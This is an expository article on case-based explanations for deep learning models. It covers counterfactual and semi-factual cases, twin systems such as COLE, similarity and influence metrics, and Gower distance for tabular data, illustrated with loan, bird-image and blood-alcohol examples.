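# Case-based explanation of deep learning systems for images, text and tabular data

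## What a case-based explanation is and what must be decided to produce one

A case-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing a concrete example, usually one from the model's training data. Such explanations are most needed for neural networks, which turn an input into a prediction through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, and there are far too many for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by reading them. A person can, however, look at similar past inputs and the answers that went with them. Estate agents do this when they price a house from the sales of similar houses and adjust for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (2026) adapts this practice to explain predictions.

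Suppose a bank uses a network to accept or refuse loan applications. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, describe three applicants. John has a credit score of 700, asked for $17,000 and got the loan. Mary has a score of 300, asked for $70,000 and was refused. Mark has a score of 550 and asks for $20,000. The network accepts him, and he wants to know why. A case-based explanation shows him the case of John, who asked for a similar amount and also got his loan.

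Feature scores answer Mark's question differently, by giving each input feature a number for its share in the result. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) gives an example in which income contributes 40% towards a loan approval and the debt ratio 25%. For an image, the scores usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. Mark would learn from the scores which features mattered, but not what a successful application looks like. John's case shows him a whole successful application, but he has to guess which parts of it counted.

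Mark's application is the query, the input whose prediction needs explaining. John's is a case, an example used to explain a prediction, and the bank's stored applications form the case base.

### Factual, counterfactual and semi-factual cases, and prototypes

John is a factual case because he resembles the query and has the label that the network predicted for the query. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) draws a comparison with common law, where lawyers cite precedents with similar facts and the same outcome. They also cite ones with similar facts and a different outcome, which shows what made the difference.

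A counterfactual case is close to the query but receives a different prediction. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that show only real examples, defines it as the training example x′ closest to the query x among those with h(x′) ≠ h(x), where h(x) is the network's prediction for x. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead requires the label recorded for x′ in the training data to differ from h(x), whatever the network predicts for x′. The two definitions can therefore select different cases when the network misclassifies training examples.

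Mary is the only one of the bank's applicants who can serve as Mark's counterfactual case, and she is a poor one. She asked for $50,000 more than he did and her score is 250 points lower, so he cannot tell which difference led to her refusal. An applicant with Mark's score who asked for $70,000 would be far more useful, since the network in Aryal and Keane's example would refuse that application too, but no such person has applied. Real data sets have the same problem. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that good counterfactual cases are hard to find among real examples because the examples are too sparse.

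A semi-factual case differs noticeably from the query yet receives the same prediction. For Mark, it might be an application for $65,000 with a score of 550, which the network would still accept. Mark thought that asking for more would get him rejected like Mary, and this case shows him roughly how much more he could ask for. The formula of Poché and colleagues selects the training example farthest from x among those with h(x′) = h(x). On its own, this would select the accepted applicant least like Mark, so they also require the case to lie in the direction of the nearest decision boundary, the border in the input space where the prediction changes. Aryal and Keane instead set four conditions: the same prediction, a difference in a key feature (ideally just one), similar values for all other features, and a combination of values that is plausible given the data.

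The choice between these kinds affects what people believe. According to the psychological work that Poché and colleagues review, counterfactuals strengthen the link people see between a feature and an outcome, while semi-factuals weaken it. If Mark learns that he could have borrowed $65,000, he will conclude that the amount matters less than he supposed and want to know what matters more. Aryal and Keane's method supplies this by identifying a second feature, in his case the credit score, whose contribution to the acceptance grows as the requested amount rises.

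Mark's $65,000 application is also an invented point, computed by an algorithm. Such points are common. Aryal and Keane collected about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals that eight methods had produced on seven tabular data sets, and most were generated points. Poché and colleagues prefer real examples for two reasons. The first is that real examples are plausible by definition, whereas in 2023 even the newest image generators did not reliably produce plausible pictures for this purpose, though this may no longer be true. The second is that generating an image requires another model, whose workings then need explaining as well.

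A prototype is an example, or part of one, that someone has chosen or a network has learned to represent a class or group. The bank might pick one application as typical of those it accepts and show it to every successful applicant, including Mark and John. That application would be less informative about Mark in particular than John's is. But a query's nearest neighbours can be atypical of their class, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Searching a whole case base for them also takes more computation than comparing the query with a handful of prototypes. Some methods learn a prototype by blending several training examples, which can produce a plausible loan application but, with photographs, may produce an image that doesn't look like a photograph of anything.

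### How a row, an image and a sentence become numbers

A network computes only with numbers. A row of tabular data needs little conversion. Amounts and scores go in directly or after rescaling, and a category such as "self-employed" can become a column that holds 1 or 0. An image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. For a sentence, a program first splits the text into words or pieces of words. Each piece has its own list of numbers, often several hundred or more, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network.

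From there on, the network processes all three kinds of data in the same way. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network computes for an input at one of its layers. Many authors call the space of all such vectors the latent space. Two photographs of the same kind of bird may match in hardly any pixels if the bird sits on the left in one and flies in the other. But a network that has learned to name birds will tend to give them similar representations in its later layers.

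Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data, in which each feature, such as age or the number of past strokes, means something by itself, from raw data such as images and text. In raw data, a single pixel or word is of little use alone, and the meaning comes from the combination.

### The four decisions

Anyone who builds a case-based explanation must decide what counts as a case, which space to measure similarity in, which few cases to select and how to show them.

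For the bank, a case is one row. For a photograph or a text, a case can be the whole or a part of it, such as the head of a bird or one sentence from a long review. Rudin and colleagues argue against comparing wholes when different parts of an input resemble different things. They give the example of a recipe for cheesecake with strawberry topping, which shares its sauce with a strawberry pancake and everything else with a plain cheesecake, so it makes more sense to compare it with both, part by part. Smaller parts allow closer matches, but each includes less of the surrounding context.

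The choice of space can change which case is nearest. An invented fourth applicant, Ann, asked for $20,500 and has a credit score of 320. If the bank measures straight-line distance in dollars and points, Mark is about 550 from Ann and about 3,004 from John, so Ann is the nearest neighbour, but only because dollars come in larger numbers than points. If the bank first divides each column by its range among the four applicants ($53,000 and 400 points), the distances become 0.58 for Ann and 0.38 for John, and John is nearest.

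Distances between raw inputs describe the data rather than the network, as Poché and colleagues note. With these distances, two networks that work quite differently would receive the same explanation as long as they made the same predictions. To reflect how the network works, a method can measure distances between the network's representations of the inputs, or weight each feature by its importance to the network. Formulas that rank training examples in these ways are called relevance metrics, and researchers disagree about which is best.

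Selection usually starts from the k nearest neighbours, the k training examples closest to the query, with k small enough for a person to look at them all. However, a neighbour may receive a different prediction from the query, which makes it confusing as support for the query's prediction, and Poché and colleagues complain that methods do not always check for this. Where the case base is sparse, even the nearest example may be too far away to be relevant. A method may also select a counterfactual and a semi-factual case together to show roughly where the boundary runs between them, although a straight line from one to the other can cross a winding boundary several times. Methods can instead select by influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the network's output for the query, rather than by similarity. This can favour outliers, because examples on which the network makes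 large errors in training get more influence.

The last decision is how to display the cases, because even a well-chosen case can fail at this stage. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may think the network found them similar because of their colour when it relied on their shape, and the pictures alone don't show which feature it used. For tabular data, *Comparables XAI* notes that reasoning from one example to another becomes demanding when the examples are houses described by size, position, age and many other attributes.

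The answers depend on the data type. A table row mixes units and categories in named columns, so someone has to put the columns on a common scale before measuring distance, and the viewer has to compare cases column by column. Individual pixels in an image mean nothing on their own, so similarity has to come from the network's representation. The viewer can take in an image at a glance but needs to know which part of it counted. The meaning of a text depends on the order and context of its words, and a text takes time to read, which limits how many cases a viewer will read and how long they can be.

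### Origin in case-based reasoning

Case-based explanations descend from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI that used past cases to solve problems. It grew out of Roger Schank's work on how people use memories of earlier situations to deal with new ones. The first such system, CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner developed at Yale and described in 1983, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. In one of its examples, a financial consultant facing a difficult credit decision remembers a company that was in similar trouble (retrieve) and so recommends refusal (reuse). In the full cycle, the consultant would then test that advice and repair it if it failed (revise), and store the new case for later (retain).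 Explanations of neural networks generally use only the retrieve step, since the network has already supplied the answer. Their cases also contain much less information. Aamodt and Plaza expected a typical case to have richer content than a list of feature values with a class attached, and a solution that the system could adapt. CASEY, a system for heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's features. A collection of labelled photographs contains no such explanations, so a retrieved photograph can show a user that something similar had this label, but not why.

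### Explanation after training, or reasoning by cases from the start

A developer can add a case-based explanation after training, without changing the network, by using a separate program to retrieve the cases. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. If the program is a nearest-neighbour retriever that uses the same data as the network and takes information from the network, the two form a twin system. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) traces this idea back to 1999.

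The alternative is to build a network that compares the input with cases as part of computing its prediction. In 2018, Li and colleagues built one that recognises handwritten digits by their distance to 15 learned prototypes. In 2019, Chen and colleagues published ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a bird photograph with prototypical patches from training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and combines the similarity scores into a prediction. A post-hoc explanation makes the comparison after the prediction, so someone has to show that it reflects what the network did, a property known as fidelity.

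Rudin and colleagues argue strongly that explaining an opaque model, when an interpretable one could replace it, risks giving people a false account of the opaque model. They also deny that interpretable models must in general be less accurate. Their argument is strongest when a developer can still choose the model. It is of little use to a hospital or bank that already depends on a network and cannot retrain it.

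Pradeep and colleagues sort the field similarly in their survey of 101 articles. Pure systems use cases both to predict and to explain, twin systems explain another model's predictions, and hybrid systems combine cases with other techniques such as feature scores. They found substantial work on pure and twin systems and relatively little on hybrids. Most systems gave fixed explanations and did not let users ask follow-up questions.

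A network with the comparison built in is still only partly transparent. ProtoPNet can match a patch of the query to a sparrow's head, but the match is a distance between two representations, both computed by many layers of an ordinary network. Nauta and colleagues therefore devised an addition to ProtoPNet that alters the hue or shape in an image and records how much the similarity score changes. This gives the viewer some evidence of whether the network matched the two patches by colour or by shape.

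## How similarity is measured as the network sees it

A relevance metric takes two examples and returns one number. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) write it as R(z, z′), where z is the query x with its predicted label, since its true label is not yet known, and z′ is a training example x′ with its recorded label y′. The case to show is the training example with the highest R, or the k examples with the highest values. The formulas are the same for loan applications, photographs and news articles. The metrics differ in which vectors they compare and how.

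### Distances between inputs and between representations

The Euclidean metric uses straight-line distance:

R(z, z′) = −‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

φ(x) is the vector that stands for the input x, and the double bars denote a vector's length. To compute the squared distance, one subtracts the two vectors entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The minus sign gives the nearest example the highest score.

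The cosine metric compares directions:

R(z, z′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

The dot in the numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Dividing by the lengths can help or harm. If φ(x) counts how often each word appears in an article, an article with every count doubled has a cosine of 1 with the original, which is sensible because both are about the same thing. But an applicant with a credit score of 300 who asks for $20,000 also has a cosine of 1 with an applicant who has a score of 600 and asks for $40,000, although a bank would not treat them alike.

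With φ(x) = x, both formulas compare raw inputs without using the network. The comparison depends on the network if φ(x) is instead the representation at one of its layers. Each number in a representation is an activation, and each position is a feature the network has learned. Hanawa and colleagues tried both the last layer before the output and all the layers joined into one vector.

The choice of layer affects which cases come back. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dong, Boström and colleagues searched for the neighbours of a photograph of a blue car on a white background at different layers of ResNet18, an image network with 20 convolutional layers. The earliest layers returned pictures with similar colours but little common structure. Middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. Some pictures from the deepest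 layers shared little with the query except wheels and the general form of a land vehicle. This is the researchers' reading of results for one photograph, but it fits what others have found about deep networks. It also makes choosing a layer difficult, because the layers closest to the decision can return cases whose resemblance to the query is hard for a viewer to see.

### Twin systems

Another weakness of distances between representations is that they count all activations equally, although some matter much more to the prediction than others. A twin system can correct this by passing information from the network to the retriever about what matters.

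In *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, Keane and Kenny (2019) give the example of a network that predicts house prices accurately but cannot explain its predictions. They pair it with a nearest-neighbour retriever that searches the same data for similar houses. If the network weights location heavily, the retriever does too, so it ranks a house in the same area above one with the same floor space elsewhere.

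Their definition sets four conditions:

1. **Two techniques.** The system combines a neural network with a case-based technique, usually a k-nearest-neighbour search.
2. **Separate modules.** The two run independently, side by side.
3. **Common dataset.** Both use the same data.
4. **Information mapped from one to the other.** A description of what the network has learned, in the form of feature weights, goes into the retrieval step.

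The definition also includes a division of labour, in which the network supplies the accuracy and the retriever supplies the explanation. It excludes many systems that merely contain both techniques. In one medical system from 1997, for example, a network proposed hypotheses that directed the search for cases, but the system's main purpose was to reach a diagnosis, not to explain the network.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) widened the fourth condition in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*. The information from the network can now be feature importances or just its predictions, and it can guide the adaptation of cases as well as their retrieval. They needed the change to cover counterfactual and semi-factual cases, because one of their counterfactual methods takes only predictions from the network. As a result, readers can no longer infer much from the term "twin system" about how closely the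 retriever follows the network's internal computation.

The older twin systems mostly used global weights, which give each feature the same weight for every query. A common way to find such a weight was to set the feature to zero throughout the training data and measure how much the network's predictions changed. Global weights assume that a feature matters equally for every query, but 50 points of credit score may decide the outcome for an applicant near a bank's cutoff and make no difference to one with a score of 800. Local weights avoid this assumption because they are set for each query. In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham made many random variations of a query, had the network label them, fitted a linear model to the results and used its coefficients to weight the features when searching for cases. Keane and Kenny found 21 earlier twin systems in the literature, but fewer than a handful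 of papers seriously examined which weighting describes a network best.

### Contributions Oriented Local Explanations

Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE) is the answer that Kenny and Keane (2019) proposed in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The contribution of feature i is

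cᵢ = xᵢ wᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ its weight. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero, and a feature with a large value contributes little if its weight is tiny. So COLE searches for cases with similar contributions rather than similar values.

A network with several layers has no single weight per feature, because a feature's effect depends on the values of the others. COLE therefore estimates the contributions directly, using the methods that produce saliency maps. The procedure is as follows:

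1. The network predicts a class for every training example.
2. For each example, a saliency method computes how much each feature contributed to each class. The result is a table with one row per class and one column per feature.
3. COLE keeps the row for the class that the network predicted. If the network has a single output for a yes-or-no decision, there is only one row to keep.
4. It does the same for the query.
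5. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search, with no further weighting, finds the stored rows closest to the query's row.
6. The user sees the original table rows or images to which those stored rows belong.

Kenny and Keane tested three saliency methods for step 2, and DeepLIFT gave the closest match between retriever and network. DeepLIFT compares the activations for an input with those for a reference input and traces the difference in the output back to the features.

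For tabular data, the features in step 2 are the columns. For images, Kenny and Keane start from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. If only the output layer comes after that layer, step 2 becomes a multiplication:

cᵢ = aᵢ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i in the last layer before the output, and wᵢ is the weight connecting it to the predicted class. If more layers lie between the features and the output, DeepLIFT has to trace the contributions back through them.

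Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cardinal. Its last layer has three features, which respond to a crest, green leaves and a long tail. (Real features rarely have such clear meanings.) Their weights for the class "cardinal" are (3, 0.2, 1). The network also predicts "cardinal" for two training photographs, A and B.

| | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activations | Distance by contributions |
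|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 4, 0.5) | (3, 0.8, 0.5) | – | – |
| Case A | (1, 1, 0.5) | (3, 0.2, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Case B | (0.2, 4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.8 | 2.4 |

B is nearer by activations, because it has as many leaves as the query. A is nearer by contributions, because it has the same crest and the difference in leaves shrinks from 3 to 0.6 after multiplication by 0.2. A user shown B, a bird with hardly any crest among many leaves, may conclude that the network recognises cardinals by leaves, although the leaves supplied 0.8 of the query's total of 4.3 and the crest supplied 3. A user shown A gets the more accurate impression that the crest was the main reason. But A doesn't show that the network responded strongly to the leaves, which a developer looking for unwanted behaviour might want to know.

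Another reason to prefer contributions is that the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary, like the scales of dollars and points on a loan application. Dividing the leaf activations by 10 and multiplying their weight by 10 would leave both the network's outputs and the contributions unchanged. But the activation distances would become 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, so A would now be nearer by that measure too.

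Contributions to one class's score may not show why the network chose that class over another. Suppose the network can also predict a second crested species, with weights (3, 0, 1). The query scores 4.3 for "cardinal" and 3.5 for the other species, and the whole difference of 0.8 comes from the leaves. The crest adds the same amount to both scores, so it helps explain why "cardinal" scored highly but not why it scored higher than the other species. If the retriever used the differences between the two sets of weights, B would be at a distance of 0 from the query and A at 0.6. COLE as published doesn't use these differences.

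According to Keane and colleagues, searching by contributions tends to retrieve cases that the network assigned to the same class as the query because of similar features. The search does not guarantee this, because contribution vectors for different classes can lie close together even though they are computed from different weights. A developer who wants only cases with the same prediction needs to filter for them.

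### Gradients and influence

The metrics described so far compare what the network computes for two inputs after training, so they cannot show whether a training example contributed to the prediction. Gradient-based metrics address this by measuring how each example affects the network's weights.

They start from the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For classification, it is usually

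ℓ(z; θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

where θ stands for all the network's trained weights and p is the probability that the network gives to label y for input x. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The gradient g(z) contains one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient.

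The influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimates what would have happened without a particular training example. An exact answer would require training the network again without the example and measuring how the loss on the query changes. For a case base of 50,000 images, that means 50,000 further training runs. The influence function approximates the result from the network as it stands:

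R(z, z′) = g(z)·H⁻¹g(z′)

H is the Hessian of the training loss, a square table that records how the gradient for each weight changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. H⁻¹g(z′) estimates how the weights would shift if z′ were absent, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The dot product with g(z) converts this shift into a change in the loss on the query. In a network with a single weight, gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 and an H of 2 give 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.1. With an H of 0.2, the result is 1, because removing an example shifts the weight further when the loss is flatter. A positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example supports the prediction, while a negative value means that it works against the prediction.

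Leaving out the Hessian gives the dot product of the two gradients, g(z)·g(z′), which estimates how far one small training step on z′ would lower the loss on the query. The cosine of the loss gradients also divides by their lengths:

R(z, z′) = g(z)·g(z′) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(z′)‖)

Dividing by the gradients' lengths matters because outliers tend to have very long gradients. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), an ordinary training example has (0.9, 0.1) and an outlier has (5, 20). The dot product ranks the outlier first, with 5 against 0.9, even though the outlier's gradient points mostly in another direction. The cosine is 0.99 for the ordinary example and 0.24 for the outlier. Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function and the dot product selected the same few training examples with long gradients for many queries, and they recommended the gradient cosine after testing 14 metrics.

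They also explain why the gradient cosine favours cases with the right label. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, it splits into two factors:

R(z, z′) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The vector r is the model's error on an example, which is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Suppose a three-class model gives the query probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), so that its predicted label is the first class and r is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). A training example of that class with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an error of (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the cosine between the two errors is 0.96. A training example of the second class with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has an error of (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and its cosine with the query's error is −0.65. The first factor is never negative when the labels match, so it lowers the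 ranking of examples with other labels, while the second factor is higher for similar inputs. The output layer of a typical classifier is a logistic regression on the last representation, so the same formula holds for gradients of that layer's weights alone, with representations in place of x and x′.

The gradient cosine shows whether two examples pull the weights in the same direction, but it no longer estimates how much the training example changed the prediction. This matters little to a user who wants to see a similar case, but it matters more to a developer looking for the training data responsible for an error, because the example they need may be an outlier with a large effect.

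### Example attribution

A ranked list doesn't say how much of the prediction each case accounts for. Example attribution does. As Dong and colleagues define it, it assigns a weight αᵢ to each training example so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction:

prediction = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

Their method gets these weights from a nearest-neighbour classifier. It passes the training data and the query through the trained network up to a chosen layer, then finds the k training examples whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Each of these gets a weight of 1/k, and the rest get 0. If k is 10 and the neighbours are eight cats and two dogs, the weighted labels are 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, so the classifier predicts a cat from those ten pictures alone.

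However, the retrieved examples explain the classifier's prediction, which can differ from the network's. Dong and colleagues report that the classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18 when they chose a suitable layer, and that the layer mattered much more than k. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, layers 16 and 19 worked well and layer 15 did much worse. But two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Anyone using the method should at least check that the classifier and the network agree on the query.

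An earlier method splits up a score that comes from a network's own output layer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the score for a class, before its conversion into a probability, can be a weighted sum over the training examples:

score(x) = α₁ a(x₁)·a(x) + α₂ a(x₂)·a(x) + … + αₙ a(xₙ)·a(x)

where a(x) is the last representation of x. This works if the developer first retrains the output layer with a penalty on large weights. When that training has converged, the pull of the examples exactly balances the pull of the penalty, so the layer's weights are themselves a weighted sum of the training representations. The values of α come from the errors on the training examples. They are positive for examples of the class in question and negative for the rest, and they are close to zero for examples on which the network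 is already confident and correct. A case can therefore count as evidence for a class or against it.

With a large case base, thousands of examples may each receive a small share, too many for a user to look at. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) replace the output layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundaries depend only on the training examples that are near them or on the wrong side. All other examples get a share of exactly zero, and a setting controls how many keep a nonzero share. Like Yeh and colleagues' method, this explains a network with a new output layer, so its fidelity to the original network depends on how similarly the two behave.

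### What each metric needs

The metrics differ widely in what they require of the model and the computer. The table leaves out the inputs, which every method must keep so that it can show them, and applies to systems that compute as much as they can in advance.

| Metric | Access to the model | Gradients | Stored per training example | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Predicted label only | None | Nothing extra | Comparison with the case base |
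| Distance between representations | Activations of one layer | None | One number per activation | One run of the network, then comparison |
| COLE, output-layer version | Last activations and output weights | None | One number per feature | One run, a multiplication, then comparison |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | All layers | None for the weights, but a backward pass | One number per feature | A forward and a backward pass, then comparison |
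| Gradient cosine | All weights | For every weight | One number per weight | A forward and a backward pass, then comparison of very long vectors |
| Influence function | All weights and the training loss | For every weight, plus the Hessian | One number per weight | As above, plus an approximation of H⁻¹g(z) |

*Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) used a version of ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights. At four bytes per number, the gradient for one image takes up 44 megabytes, and the gradients for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take up 2.2 terabytes. The network's last representation of an image has only 512 numbers, so the representations of all 50,000 images fit into about 100 megabytes. A system can avoid storing the gradients by recomputing them, but then every query requires 50,000 backward passes.

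The Hessian is even larger, with 121 trillion entries for a network of 11 million weights. Programs therefore never write it out, and instead approximate its effect on one gradient at a time. Even so, a single query can take hours, according to an estimate cited by Yolcu and colleagues. Hanawa and colleagues left the influence function out of their tests on MobileNetV2, a network with only 2.2 million weights, because it took too long. Language models with billions of weights need further approximations.

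One shortcut uses only the weights of the output layer. With 512 features and ten classes, that leaves 5,120 weights, but the result leaves out any effect that a training example had on the earlier layers. Another shortcut compresses the gradients with a random projection, which multiplies them by a table of random numbers and roughly preserves their dot products. Compressing each gradient of the 11-million-weight network to 100 numbers would shrink the stored gradients to 20 megabytes, but the random table would need 4.4 gigabytes.

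Sarvmaili and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the input. Their method, HD-Explain, records how the log-probability of an example's label would change with each input value, along with the log-probabilities of all the classes. This gives 3,082 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, however large the network is. The score for a pair of examples combines the similarity of these vectors with the similarity of the inputs. Because the score depends on raw inputs, the method became worse at finding a training image when the researchers gave it a horizontally flipped copy. Applying the method to a later layer reduced the problem.

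COLE needs a little more preparation than a plain search over representations. On a MacBook Pro, Kenny and Keane computed the contributions for 67,557 positions from the game Connect-4, with 126 features each, in about 40 seconds, and for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 features each, in about 110 minutes. This computation is needed only once. After that, a new query took less than 30 seconds for its contributions and less than 0.05 seconds for the search.

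A bank that rents its model from a supplier may see only the model's predictions. That rules out every metric in the table except the distance between raw inputs. The bank could still improve this distance with Nugent and Cunningham's local weights, which require many predictions for variations of the query but no access to the inside of the network.

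## Retrieving and showing rows of tabular data

A nearest-neighbour search needs a single number for how far apart two rows are, but the columns of a table measure different things. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to a 35-year-old renter who earns $40,000. The case base contains two other applicants whom the bank refused:

| | Age | Income | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 35 | $40,000 | Renter |
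| Case A | 36 | $41,000 | Owner |
| Case B | 45 | $60,000 | Renter |

If the housing column holds 1 for owners and 0 for renters, straight-line distance treats the difference between owning and renting as equal to a one-dollar difference in income. Housing then makes up about a millionth of A's squared distance from the query. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead, housing makes up a third. Neither fraction measures how much housing matters to a loan decision. If an applicant left the income field blank, the formula gives no distance.

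### Gower distance

The usual remedy is a distance that Gower published in 1971. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives it as a weighted average over the columns:

g(x, x′) = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₚdₚ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₚ)

For a numeric column, the distance d between two values is their absolute difference divided by the column's range in the data. For a categorical column, d is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. Every column therefore contributes a number between 0 and 1, whatever its units.

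Suppose the bank's applicants span 50 years of age and $100,000 of income. The distances from the query are then:

| | Age | Income | Housing | Equal weights | Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.110 |
| Case B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.180 |

Equal weights select B, and weights that emphasise income select A. So Gower distance removes the arbitrary effect of units, but someone still has to choose the weights.

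Equal weights also favor some features over others. A mismatch in housing adds as much distance as an income gap of $100,000, the largest in the data. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) reports from simulations that Gower distance tends to give categories much more weight than numbers, because the difference between two categories is always either the minimum or the maximum. Outliers make this imbalance worse. If one applicant earning $1 million more than the lowest earner joins the data, the income range grows tenfold and B's income difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02.

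*Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) lists several variants. Wishart's divides by the standard deviation instead of the range, and Podani's handles ordered categories. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, show that the order can matter a lot, using the example of a person's last meal, which can be none, a snack, lunch or a full meal. Simple matching makes "none" as different from "snack" as from "full". Counting steps along the scale instead puts "none" at a distance of 1/3 from "snack" and 1 from "full".

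When a value is missing, the standard rule, described in *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025), sets that column's weight to 0 for the pair of rows. This can make a row look closer than it is. If A's housing were missing, its distance with equal weights would fall from 0.343 to 0.015, because the one large difference would no longer count. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) instead treats "missing" as its own category. For numbers, it sets the difference to 1 if one value is missing and to 0 if both are. A's distance would then stay at 0.343. But two applicants who both left out their income would be treated as having the same income, which is reasonable only if leaving it out is itself informative.

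### Weights from the network

A twin system takes the weights from the network. In the loan example, suppose that, near the query, the network's refusal score falls by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, by 0.0025 for every extra year of age, and by 0.125 if the applicant owns a home. Over the full range of each column, those effects are 1 for income, 0.125 for age and 0.125 for housing. Dividing each by their sum of 1.25 gives the weights in the last column of the table, which are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The effects have to be multiplied by the range because the columns use different units, and an effect per dollar is much smaller than an effect per year.

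With these weights, Gower distance measures each difference by how far it would move the prediction. A's advantages over the query would lower the refusal score by 0.1375 and B's by 0.225. Each figure is the row's weighted distance multiplied by 1.25. The weights are valid only for applicants similar to this one.

Researchers derived such weights in several ways, mostly without citing one another. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, trace the first true twin systems to a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. From 1999, Shin, Park and colleagues tested such systems, first on semiconductor yield data and then on standard benchmark tables. They compared four ways to derive one global set of weights. Sensitivity, which is measured by setting a column to zero, and a measure called activity tended to perform best, though the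 ranking varied between data sets.

In 2004 the same group found that weights computed for each query did much better than global ones. However, they had trained a network only to produce those weights, and it made no predictions. The method therefore couldn't explain a network that a bank already used, and Keane and Kenny do not count it as a twin system.

Also in 1999, Caruana and colleagues took a different approach with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They compared patients by measuring the distance between their activations in the network's hidden layer. Few researchers pursued this method for tabular data, which Keane and Kenny suggest may be because it seemed less transparent. A clinician can interpret a weight on a patient's age more easily than a hidden activation, which doesn't correspond to a named feature.

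In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) took local weights from a linear model fitted around each query. They tested these weights on a network that predicts blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex and last meal, the amount drunk and the time spent drinking. Variations closer to the query count for more in the fit. This matters because blood alcohol rises and then falls over time, so a line fitted equally to points on both sides of the peak could have quite the wrong slope.

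One of their examples shows what a global set of weights would miss. For a man who had drunk nothing, only the amount drunk mattered in the fitted model, because body weight and drinking time do not affect a blood alcohol level of zero. The system retrieved the case of another man who had drunk nothing and treated the two men's differences in weight and drinking time as irrelevant.

Per-query weights do not always describe a network better. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier agreed with a network on seven tabular data sets. Agreement averaged 0.911 without weights, 0.944 and 0.949 with the two global methods tested on all seven sets, and only 0.933 with the 2005 method. COLE, which searches by contributions, reached between 0.979 and 0.990, depending on the saliency method.

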